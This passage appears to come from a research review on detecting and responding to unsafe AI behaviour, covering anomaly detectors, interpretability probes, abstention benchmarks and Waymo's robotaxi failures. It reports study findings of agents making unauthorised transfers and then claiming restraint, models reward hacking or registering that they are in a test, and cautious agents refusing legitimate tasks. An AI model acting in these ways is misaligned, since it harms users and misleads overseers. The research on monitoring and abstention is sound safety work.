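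One detector measured the Mahalanobis distance between a new case's activations and those of the trusted cases. Its average AUROC was 82% for Mistral and 74% for Llama. Another detector, closer to Christiano's proposal, estimated how much the model's choice between "yes" and "no" would change if parts of the network had their average activity instead. Its AUROC was 85% for Mistral and 73% for Llama, which was no better overall than a detector that applied the same scoring rule to activations.

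The results varied greatly between tasks. These are AUROCs averaged over the detectors:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 96% | 97% |
| Addition | 86% | 93% |
| City populations | 91% | 49% |
| Sentiment of a text | 49% | 53% |

Llama had learned the faulty rule for city populations, but the detectors did no better than guessing. The most common correct answer in that task also switched from "true" for easy questions to "false" for hard ones. This may have misled the detectors, although they did well with Mistral on the same task. Detectors based on activations mostly failed on the same tasks, so using several would add little protection.

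Some detectors could examine the test cases in advance, without labels, as Rejectron does. The best of these averaged an AUROC of 94% for Mistral and 79% for Llama. Such detectors would not help developers who need to catch a harmful act the first time it happens. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the method may be useful when the stakes are low, but needs better detectors and more realistic tests before high-stakes use.

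### Reading what the activity means

Other researchers look for signs of particular kinds of misbehaviour in a model's activity. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, report that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking, the kind of cheating that Vaid studied. They built probes that detect this signal as the model works. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected individual neurons by what activates them and how they affect the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

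Developers may not always know which signals to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translate a model's activations into readable text. They train two copies of the model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the text must carry much of the information in the activation.

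Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was in a test, although its replies did not mention this. An input detector could easily miss the difference between a test and real use, so internal monitoring could help a great deal here. But the method's training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

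*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team needs interpretability tools now because monitors that read a model's replies and written reasoning may become less effective as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

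### Does this rescue novelty detection?

Mechanistic anomaly detection keeps the general method of novelty detection but applies it to the network's internal processes instead of its inputs. Engineers still fit a detector to trusted cases and set a threshold, and they still don't need examples of harm. The method now assumes that dangerous behaviour has unusual causes inside the network. Probes for reward hacking and translations of the network's activations into text are closer to a replacement for novelty detection, because they can reveal a harmful process even if it is common.

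The revised premise is plausible for emergent misalignment if the trusted cases come from the model before fine-tuning. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They found that fine-tuning on harmful examples strengthened internal features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. By strengthening individual features directly, they could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They could also return misaligned models almost to normal.

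A detector fitted to the earlier model's normal activity might flag such a change. If engineers fitted it to the fine-tuned model instead, the strengthened features would count as normal. The choice of reference matters as much here as it does for inputs. Vetter and colleagues linked the features to stories about villains and domination in pretraining text, so they may be unusual for an assistant but not for the underlying model.

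Researchers also disagree about how consistent the internal change is. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues, who found similar changes in separately fine-tuned models and used findings from one model to suppress misalignment in another. *An Emergent Mirage* found little evidence of a stable internal signature. If the change differs from model to model, a probe built for one model may fail on another, though an anomaly detector fitted to each model could still work.

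Engineers can also compare a fine-tuned model with the original, without waiting for a harmful reply. Shone and Dunlap compared two such models neuron by neuron, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. This method looks for novelty in the model itself, and developers can use it before release.

The GPT-4o update would probably be harder to catch this way. OpenAI meant to change the model's behaviour, so a comparison with the previous version would have found many differences, most of them presumably harmless. The previous version must also have had some tendency to agree with users, and the update may only have strengthened it. An anomaly detector could have flagged the increase, but someone would still have had to decide how much agreement was too much.

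## Experiments on agents that can stop, decline or ask

A timely alarm prevents harm only if it leads to a response that is safer than continuing. The fourth premise of the safety argument is that a safe and practical response exists. The theorems on asking for help assume this premise, but researchers have begun to test it on language-model agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as email, file systems and payment services. These agents have to notice a problem and stop before they do damage, but still finish the tasks that have no problem.

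### Unfamiliar requests and faulty ones

An agent may have reason to stop when its situation is unlike its training, or when the request is impossible, underspecified or risky. Many requests have only one of these features. "Clean up my Gmail" is a familiar request, but the agent can't tell whether to archive messages or delete them. A request to index a collection of letters in a rare dialect may be very unlike the training data, yet clear and harmless.

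Most tests of abstention use faulty requests. They measure whether a system stops when it should, but provide little direct evidence on whether novelty is a good reason to stop. They are still relevant to novelty detection because Plaut's approach relies on agents that act on their own doubts. An agent that continues when two files plainly contradict each other may also continue when a situation only seems strange.

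### Questions with no good answer

The simplest tests involve a single answer and no tools. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 data sets, which include more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. In one question, a dog's owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but leaves out the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise, depend on personal views or have no known answer.

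The category closest to novelty contains questions about events after a model's training, when the correct answer may have changed. Even these questions can look ordinary, because their wording doesn't reflect the change. On one data set of such questions, models that answered more accurately tended to be worse at abstaining.

Model size made almost no difference to abstention, with 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter Llama models abstaining on a similar average share of unanswerable questions. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning worsened abstention by an average of 24% in two models. Their written reasoning often expressed doubt, but they then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing facts. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain. A better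 detector would not fix this, because the failure comes after the model has registered that the question is unanswerable.

A system prompt that described when to abstain did raise recall, without many more needless abstentions. Newer models also suggest that the tendency to guess can change quickly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from a company that compares AI models, measures it as

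guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined).

In autumn 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that September that OpenAI's rate at maximum effort fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra.

The most accurate model guessed more often than a less accurate one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score, which counts right answers minus wrong ones, was 46, so it gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions and guessed on roughly two-thirds of those it failed to answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Its net score and guessing rate imply about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions.

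A model could reach a low guessing rate by declining nearly every question, so a low rate does not by itself make a model useful. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. The net score rewards knowledge as well as restraint. Net scores have risen a great deal since Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, when the best models scored only slightly above zero. The company has since made the test harder by removing questions that had become too easy.

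### Tasks that differ in one detail

An agent can do damage before it gives any answer, so in *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models in 42 simulated environments with working tools. They wrote a program that generated 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and decline the other or ask about it. The two tasks differ in one respect, often a name in the request, a value in a file or a tool.

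An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25%. For tasks that change something, such as sending an email, a program checks whether the agent took the critical action, and a language model judges whether the agent's final message declined or asked. For tasks that only require a report, the result depends only on the language model's judgement of the message.

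In 166 of the pairs, the agent could find the problem before using any tool. In the other 97, it could find it only during the task. The table gives the average score of the 17 models for each kind of problem:

| Problem | Example | When visible | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | "Send the patient's record", with no patient named | At the outset | 51% |
| Ambiguous action | "Clean up my Gmail" | At the outset | 39% |
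| Conflicting requirements | A flight out of Paris on the day the user travels to Paris | At the outset | 33% |
| High stakes without justification | Posting the user's salary details to the whole company | At the outset | 36% |
| Inadequate tools | A Slack message, with only email tools available | At the outset | 67% |
| Failure of an essential tool | The third of four necessary steps always returns an error | During the task | 56% |
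| Conflicting evidence | The user says 2 pm and the calendar says 3 pm | During the task | 28% |
| Newly discovered risk | Files in a temporary folder carry the label "do not delete" | During the task | 55% |

The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, passed 59.5% and 59.4% of pairs, and the average was 45.7%. On average, models correctly handled 81% of the tasks they should do, but only 59% of those they should decline or ask about. Whether a problem was visible at the outset did not predict how hard it was. Agents were much better at recognising missing or broken tools than conflicts between two pieces of information.

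A novelty detector might do badly on these pairs. If two requests differ only in one name or one time of day, a score for the whole input will be nearly the same for both, so the detector will probably stop both tasks or neither, and either result fails the pair. The detector might flag an error from a tool that always worked in training, but it would not flag a calendar entry for 3 pm.

### Stopping too late

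On the tasks they should have declined, agents went ahead without any refusal in 20% of runs. In 18%, they took no critical action but never told the user about the problem. This does no direct harm, but the user might assume that the work is done.

In another 2.6% of runs, the agent took the critical action or delivered the forbidden result but claimed to have held back. Seven models cancelled a flight and only then pointed out that the rebooking instructions were contradictory, which left the user without a flight. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that the required verification tool was missing. On tasks that change something, these two models acted and then claimed restraint in 10.1% and 8.6% of the runs where they should have abstained. A monitor that read only an agent's final message would count such cases as successes.

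Liu and colleagues also examined what agents had encountered before they failed. When a problem could emerge only during the task, 74% of failures came after a tool had already returned the relevant information. In 23% the agent never reached that information, and in 3% it acted too early. They conclude that agents fail mostly by not complying with warnings they have received.

This may overstate how much the agents recognised. In one task, location records placed a pedestrian at two points about 7 km apart within ten minutes, which would require a speed of 42 km/h. None of the ten models listed for this case noticed the contradiction, although the information was in their input. In other cases the agent clearly did notice the problem. For example, GPT-5.4 repeated a label marking a document as confidential and then reproduced its contents.

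### Is abstention a separate skill?

Liu and colleagues argue that getting better at solving tasks will not by itself teach agents when to stop. Within each model, success on one task of a pair had almost no correlation with success on the other (−0.10 on average).

They also separated an agent's ability to tell the two kinds of task apart from its general readiness to abstain. Let H be the share of tasks it should decline on which it abstains, and F the share of tasks it should do on which it abstains. The function z converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve, with z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) ≈ 1. Then

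d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)).

A higher d′ means that the agent is better at telling tasks it should decline from tasks it should do, and a higher c means that it leans more towards acting. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 discriminated about equally well (d′ was 1.73 and 1.78), but GPT-5.5 was less cautious (c was 0.47, compared with 0.01 for Opus). These figures imply that Opus abstained on about 80% of the tasks it should decline and 19% of those it should do, while GPT-5.5 abstained on about 66% and 9%.

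Abstention can improve along with other skills, but developers can't assume that it will. From Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro, d′ rose from 1.49 to 2.06, with no loss of accuracy on the tasks the agent should do. It also rose from the smallest to the largest Claude model. DeepSeek's newer model barely discriminated better than its predecessor but leaned more towards acting. All 17 models tested date from May 2026 or earlier, and companies have since released more capable ones.

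### Telling agents when to quit

Developers can try to make an agent more cautious by changing its instructions. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a test in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, smart locks and hospital records. The user's requests are well-meant but leave out something important, and the simulator tries to create difficult situations.

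The language model Qwen3-32B scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. A safety score of 0 means severe harm is likely, and 3 means there is almost no chance of harm. Qwen3-32B also simulated the tools and was one of the agents tested.

Telling the agent that it could quit at any time raised average safety by 0.17. A longer instruction raised average safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. This instruction required the agent to quit if no available action was clearly safe or if it lacked the knowledge to act carefully, but told it not to quit if it could first gather more information safely.

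In one scenario, the user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses. With the ordinary instructions, the agent sent the money to the first address. With permission to quit, it noted the ambiguity and sent the money anyway. With the longer instruction, it stopped and asked which address was right. The agent could recognise a problem without acting on it, and in this case a few sentences of instruction were enough to make it act.

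The effects of the longer instruction varied widely between models. It raised safety by 0.64 for the six proprietary models, but only by about 0.15 for the open ones. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22, and it quit 72% of tasks. GPT-5 reached 2.11 while quitting only 12%, so a model can score well on safety without quitting often. Helpfulness fell by about 0.10 for the proprietary models and rose slightly for the open ones. GPT-4o had the largest drop, 0.31.

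The small average drop in helpfulness from quitting depends on the test. Every scenario leaves out important information, so the results can't show how often an agent would quit a task that had nothing wrong with it. The agents' helpfulness averaged only about 1 out of 3 to begin with, and the scoring rules give credit for clearly explaining what information is missing. Plaut, who supervised the study, adds that it doesn't establish whether the option to quit made agents safer or whether any reminder about safety would have done so.

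Liu and colleagues' paired tasks can measure the missing downside. They told three models to check every request for ambiguity, contradictions and missing tools, and to refuse or ask if any check failed. The researchers knew the eight kinds of problem when they wrote this instruction, which probably made it more effective.

| Model | Tasks it should do | Tasks it should decline | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
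| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% → 84.7% | 44.0% → 75.1% | 40.1% → 62.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.9% → 87.6% | 43.0% → 67.0% | 36.9% → 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.1% → 56.4% | 79.0% → 92.9% | 59.1% → 51.2% |

The instruction greatly helped the two models that had acted too readily. Opus was already cautious, and with the instruction it abstained on 41% of the tasks it should have done, up from 19%. A single safety prompt for every agent could therefore make some of them much less useful. Users whose agent abstains on two-fifths of their legitimate tasks may well remove the prompt.

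### False alarms over a long task

These tasks are fairly short, and false alarms become a bigger problem as tasks get longer. If a detector wrongly interrupts each step with probability f, independently of the others, the chance of at least one interruption in n harmless steps is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, as for the CoinRun agent that asked at random. With f = 1% and n = 200, this is 87%. To keep it below 5%, f would have to be about 0.026%, or one false alarm in 3,900 steps. At their strictest threshold, the language-model monitors in MOOD flagged 0.5% of whole conversations, and their recall had already fallen to 35.5%. With a threshold nearly twenty times as strict, they would probably miss much more.

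The same calculation applies to a project made up of ten harmless tasks like those in AgentAbstain. With its ordinary instructions, Gemini 3 Flash wrongly abstained on 5.4% of such tasks, so it would have a 43% chance of interrupting the project at least once. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly abstained on 18.8%, so its chance would be 88%.

The steps of a real task are not independent, because they share files, tools and subject. If the score were identical at every step, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would interrupt only 1% of tasks, but it would flag all 200 steps of each one. If scores were identical within blocks of ten steps and independent between blocks, each task would have 20 chances of a false alarm, and 18% of tasks would be interrupted.

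The average is two alarms per task in all three cases. Correlation concentrates the alarms in fewer tasks, so they take less work to handle if a person can dismiss a whole group at once. For example, someone who confirms that an unusual file format is harmless could silence every later alarm about it. A real danger involving that format would then be easier to miss, which is the same risk as training a detector to treat Swahili as normal.

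Correlation also makes repeated checks less valuable. Suppose a dangerous plan unfolds over five steps and a detector has a 30% chance of catching it at each one. If the checks are independent, the detector catches the plan 83% of the time. If the score is the same at every step, it catches the plan only 30% of the time, because the last four checks repeat the result of the first.

### Work that is supposed to be new

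Even a perfect detector, with no false alarms, would interrupt an agent whose work really is unfamiliar, and this is often the work people most want from capable systems. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promotes its model partly for its contributions to long-open mathematical problems, and also highlights its ability to explore unknown environments and solve problems in them. Long-open problems have usually resisted familiar methods, so solving one is likely to take some new reasoning.

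Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps towards proving an open conjecture, and 300 of them are unlike anything in its training. If it asked a mathematician about each of those 300 steps and each reply took 20 minutes, the replies would take 100 hours. Many of the questions would have no known answer. In the theorems, the mentor can always demonstrate a good action, but research on an open problem has no such mentor.

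The usual reply is that caution should depend on what an action could do rather than how new it is. A false step in a proof wastes some computing time, but the agent can abandon it and try something else. If the agent writes its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, nobody has to approve each idea in advance.

An extension of Chow's rule for declining shows how the two kinds of caution are related. Let p be the probability that a step causes harm, L the size of the loss and c the cost of asking a person who would prevent it. The agent should ask when

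p × L > c.

If asking costs $10 and a failed calculation on an isolated computer costs $1, the agent should not ask even if the calculation is certain to fail. Before making a $5,000 payment that nobody can recover, it should ask if the chance of a mistake exceeds 0.2%. Novelty is evidence about how likely a mistake is, while reversibility affects how large the loss would be. Plaut prefers the term "irreparable" to "irreversible" because people can sometimes repair damage they can't reverse.

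Limiting checks to consequential actions also reduces false alarms. Suppose only ten steps of a 200-step task change anything outside the agent's workspace. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate would interrupt about 87% of harmless tasks if it checked every step, but only about 10% if it checked just those ten. Many tools are easy to sort this way. Of the 541 tools in AgentAbstain, 176 change something and the rest only look things up or check them.

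Agents do not seem to make this distinction well by themselves. In AgentAbstain, they correctly abstained on 58.5% of tasks that would change something and 61.8% of tasks that required only a report. Developers would therefore have to build the caution into the software around the agent. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, as described by Liu and colleagues, propose a checkpoint that blocks a tool call if the agent lacks a clear instruction, the necessary evidence or the authority to act, and then directs the agent to ask, verify or hand over the task.

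A checkpoint of this kind answers much of the objection, but it has weaknesses. A general tool such as a command line can list files or erase them, so its name doesn't show what a particular command will do. A report can also cause irreparable harm without changing any records, for instance by publishing employees' medical histories. And many irreversible actions are routine. An agent that sends 300 emails a day can't ask about each one without needing constant supervision again, so something still has to select the few that need a check.

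A novelty score could help with that selection, for example by flagging a payment to a new country. But it would miss the Bitcoin transfer if the agent often made such transfers, because the danger lay in the two addresses. A check for contradictions or missing information would be more useful there. For open-ended work, novelty is therefore one piece of evidence about when to ask, but a poor general reason to stop.

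Work that is both new and irreversible is the hardest for either approach. An agent that runs chemistry experiments on real equipment may take many steps no one has tried before, and a mistake could cause a fire. Developers can limit the quantities of chemicals, test in simulation first and require approval for each experiment. A chemist can then judge whether the possible damage is acceptable, even without knowing whether the experiment will work.

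## The record of robotaxis that stop or ask when unsure

These agents worked in simulations, where a badly timed stop harms nobody. Driverless robotaxis stop and ask for help on public streets. Their operators must report many failures to regulators, so robotaxis provide the clearest public record of large-scale abstention.

Most of this record comes from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. When a Waymo car is unsure how to proceed, it can send a question to a remote assistant. The assistant doesn't steer, and the car can reject the advice. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had 3,000 cars in February 2026 and about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time, or about one assistant for every 43 cars.

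### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns, but sometimes a car asks an assistant to confirm that it can go. Waymo's blog post on the outage, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

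Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The first traffic signals went dark around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for assistance rose far above their usual level. Cars wait until an assistant answers, so some stood still at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and sent its cars to park or return to their depots. Service resumed the next day, except in areas still without power.

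Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not continue without outside help. One car could stop several times, so this is not the number of stalled cars, although SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. More than 96% of them ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the other cars, which happened 62 times according to a Waymo spokesperson in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

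Robotaxis that stopped during the outage held up emergency crews. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with self-driving cars between 2 pm and midnight that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The agency received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, so the suspension did not clear the streets quickly. The agency cautions that its staff were too busy to record every incident, and that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage.

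Waymo's cars already had a procedure for dark traffic lights, which had worked in smaller outages, so a dark light was not a new kind of input. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that this was not an edge case, because California loses power all the time. The outage was unusual because hundreds of cars met dark signals at once. A detector on one car's inputs might have had nothing strange to flag, like a detector on a single trading program in a falling market.

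Waymo doesn't explain in the blog post or the filing what makes a car send a request. The trigger could be a novelty score, low confidence in a prediction or a fixed rule about dark signals, so the blackout is evidence about asking for help, not about any particular detector. It is also unclear how often cars ask on a normal day. Senator Edward J. Markey's staff asked seven companies, including Waymo, this question for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, and all seven refused to answer.

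In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written soon after the blackout, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggested three explanations. The first is that the outage cut wireless communications, so the cars could not reach their assistants. The second is that the assistants replied but the cars rejected their advice. The third is that Waymo had trouble sorting and assigning requests, which made the delays worse than a staff shortage alone would have.

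Waymo's account supports the explanation that there were too few answers for the cars' requests, and it is compatible with poor handling of the queue. Waymo doesn't mention lost communications, which several experts suspected at the time. The five quiet hours before the trouble began would fit a slow rise in requests, but might also fit cell towers running out of backup power.

### Why a normal day's staff is not enough

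A shortage of operators can develop quickly. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask one question an hour, and an operator needs 30 seconds to answer each one. The questions take 30,000 seconds of work per hour, which keeps 8.3 operators busy on average. If the cars ask independently, 12 operators will be enough about 92% of the time, and waits the rest of the time will be short.

Now suppose a blackout raises the rate to 12 questions per car per hour, or 12,000 an hour across the fleet. The company would need 100 operators to answer them all. Its 12 operators can answer only 1,440 an hour, so the backlog at first grows by 10,560 questions an hour, or 176 a minute.

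The backlog doesn't grow at this rate for long, because a car that is waiting for an answer does not ask another question. Instead, the fleet stops moving. The operators release 1,440 cars an hour, and each released car drives for an average of five minutes before it has to ask again. The fleet settles at the point where

12 × (number of cars driving) = 1,440,

which means that 120 cars are driving and 880 are standing still. Each stopped car waits about 37 minutes. The fleet gets most of the way to this state within 15 minutes, so the company has little time to call in more staff.

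A larger fleet needs fewer operators per car only if the cars' questions are independent. With 10,000 cars each asking once an hour, random variations partly cancel out, and about 96 operators would give the same reliability as 12 did for 1,000 cars. The variations don't cancel out in a blackout, because it affects all the cars in the area together, so a manager who plans from averages would hire too few operators. If a blackout covered the whole fleet, the company would need 1,000 operators, and with 96, about 90% of its cars would stand still.

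Novel inputs often share a cause, such as a storm, a new road layout or a software update. One person may be able to dismiss an agent's correlated alarms as a group, but each robotaxi waits for its own answer.

### What counts as a safe stop

Formal models usually treat abstention as a single action with a fixed and fairly low penalty. On a road, the harm from stopping depends on where the car stops, for how long, and how many others have stopped nearby. Fortune (2025) described Waymo cars that stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Smith noticed in pictures of the jams that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the cars may have had to be freed in a particular order.

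SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines levels of driving automation, includes a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that keeps the risk of a crash low. Smith has argued for four years that the standard should set a minimum for what qualifies. In his view, a car that keeps moving safely while it waits for advice, or reaches such a condition, belongs at level 4, where the system doesn't depend on a person to take over. If the car pauses in a live traffic lane in a way that a human driver would not, level 3, where a person must be ready to step in, would arguably be more accurate.

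The length of the wait for an answer can change whether a car should ask. Under the rule from the previous section, an agent should ask if the probability of harm times the loss exceeds the cost of asking. Suppose a car waiting in a traffic lane costs other people $1 a minute, and a wrong decision to cross an intersection causes $10,000 of damage. The car should then ask if the chance of harm is above 0.005% when the wait is 30 seconds, but only if it is above 0.37% when the wait is 37 minutes.

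A car that estimates a 0.1% chance of harm should therefore ask on a normal day and go ahead in a blackout. A fleet that crossed 7,000 intersections at that risk would have about seven accidents. Parking at the kerb could avoid this dilemma. If waiting there cost only 5 cents a minute, the 37 minutes would cost $1.85, and asking would again be the better choice.

Several companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars often pull over if they can't reach an assistant in time. His staff point out that this assumes the car can get off the road without the assistant's guidance. The problem is worse on a freeway, where a stopped car is a serious hazard.

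### Asking less often

After the blackout, Waymo changed its system so that its cars would send fewer confirmation requests. Staff can now mark a region as having a power failure, which gives the cars more context and lets them cross dark intersections "more decisively". A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals also triggers an internal alert. Waymo says it introduced the requests out of caution when its service was new and is adapting them to the size of its current fleet.

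Marking a region answers thousands of similar questions at once, and is probably the only practical way to handle a shared cause. But it also removes a check at intersections that have another problem. During the blackout, police officers directed traffic by hand at some intersections, and a car that treats every dark signal as routine would have to detect the officer without help. A similar but more serious risk arose when MOOD's detector learned to accept Swahili.

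California has added safeguards that don't depend on a car detecting its own uncertainty. Under rules described by Sierra Daily News, local emergency officials can order robotaxis to leave an area and stay out. State law also required companies to give emergency crews a phone line that reaches a person within 30 seconds, by July 2026.

### Going on when they should have stopped

In Waymo's best-documented failures of 2026, cars kept driving when they should have stopped or turned away. These failures led to several recalls. Because Waymo owns the cars, a recall means changing their software or where they may drive.

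Some of these failures began when the car did not recognise its situation. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Waymo describes six events in Phoenix in April in which its cars did not recognise signs that closed freeway ramps and drove past them into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the zone or may have given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. A better detector would help with the first fault but not necessarily with the second.

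The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. New software improved recognition of construction zones, changed the cars' priorities and made them slow down when they detected that they might be in such a zone. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, but between 1 October and 6 November its cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes, and that a few days later three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

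On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The detector worked, but the car responded wrongly. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made the same kind of error with their unauthorised transfers.

Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board found that on 12 January a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. All seven companies had assured Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and his staff cite this case as a reason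 to doubt those assurances.

Waymo had already issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars stopped for school buses and then set off again too early, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the new software had fixed the problem. Most of the violations it is investigating happened after Waymo said it had installed that software, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

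These cases give mixed evidence on whether dangerous inputs are unfamiliar. School buses and roadworks are common, and Waymo knew about its problems with both before they recurred. A police "traffic break", in which an officer's car weaves slowly across all lanes with its lights flashing to hold traffic back, is less familiar. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a Waymo that tried to drive past one. Hogan argues that most human drivers would slow down and follow the police car even if they had never seen a traffic break before.

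### Restricting the whole fleet

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their repeated entry into active construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety". In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department says it will keep the restriction until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then stopped using freeways in all its markets.

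On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerns closed freeway lanes, where the company reported no collisions or injuries. The other concerns intersections where a person directs traffic, and followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signals but something then blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished the software update for intersections on 6 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy for closed lanes and keeping its cars off freeways.

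This is also abstention, but people decide on it in advance for a whole type of road, using a map rather than a novelty detector. Waymo handled floods the same way, by excluding times and places with a higher risk of deep water on fast roads. The method is crude because it also rules out many safe trips, but it doesn't require a car to recognise the hazard it has repeatedly failed to recognise.

### The crash record

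Rivers reports that Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over the same distance. In March 2026, the company said its cars had 88% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse in San Francisco. Both figures are the company's own comparisons, and they depend on how well it matched the human drivers to its cars by road, time and place.

The recalls are consistent with these figures, because a fleet can have a very good average record and still fail repeatedly in one kind of situation. Waymo recorded 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. At February's rate of four million miles a week, its cars would have driven about 23 million miles in that time, or roughly two million for each incident.

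Crash rates also leave out much of the harm from stopping, such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late or a fire engine being blocked. They don't isolate the benefit of asking for help either, because they measure a whole system of sensors, software, assistants and restrictions on where the cars may go. But if the comparisons are roughly right, a system with serious faults in how it stops and asks for help can still be much safer than the human drivers it replaces.

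### From cars to general-purpose agents

The robotaxi record can show that a safeguard sometimes fails, but not how often it works. Companies report stops and crashes, not accidents that didn't happen, so the public reports of blocked streets and missed school buses would look much the same whether remote assistants prevented 20 accidents a day or none. To estimate how much asking helps, researchers would need to know how many questions the cars send, how many answers are wrong and what the cars would have done without the answers.

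The record also comes mostly from one company with a narrow task. Traffic law usually settles what a car should do, and a trained assistant can often answer its question in seconds. A person supervising a general-purpose agent may have to judge a long legal argument or a change to unfamiliar software. If overload and simple mistakes can defeat the easier kind of supervision, they will probably affect the harder kind too. Robotaxis provide no evidence about agents that avoid asking because they have learned a wrong goal.

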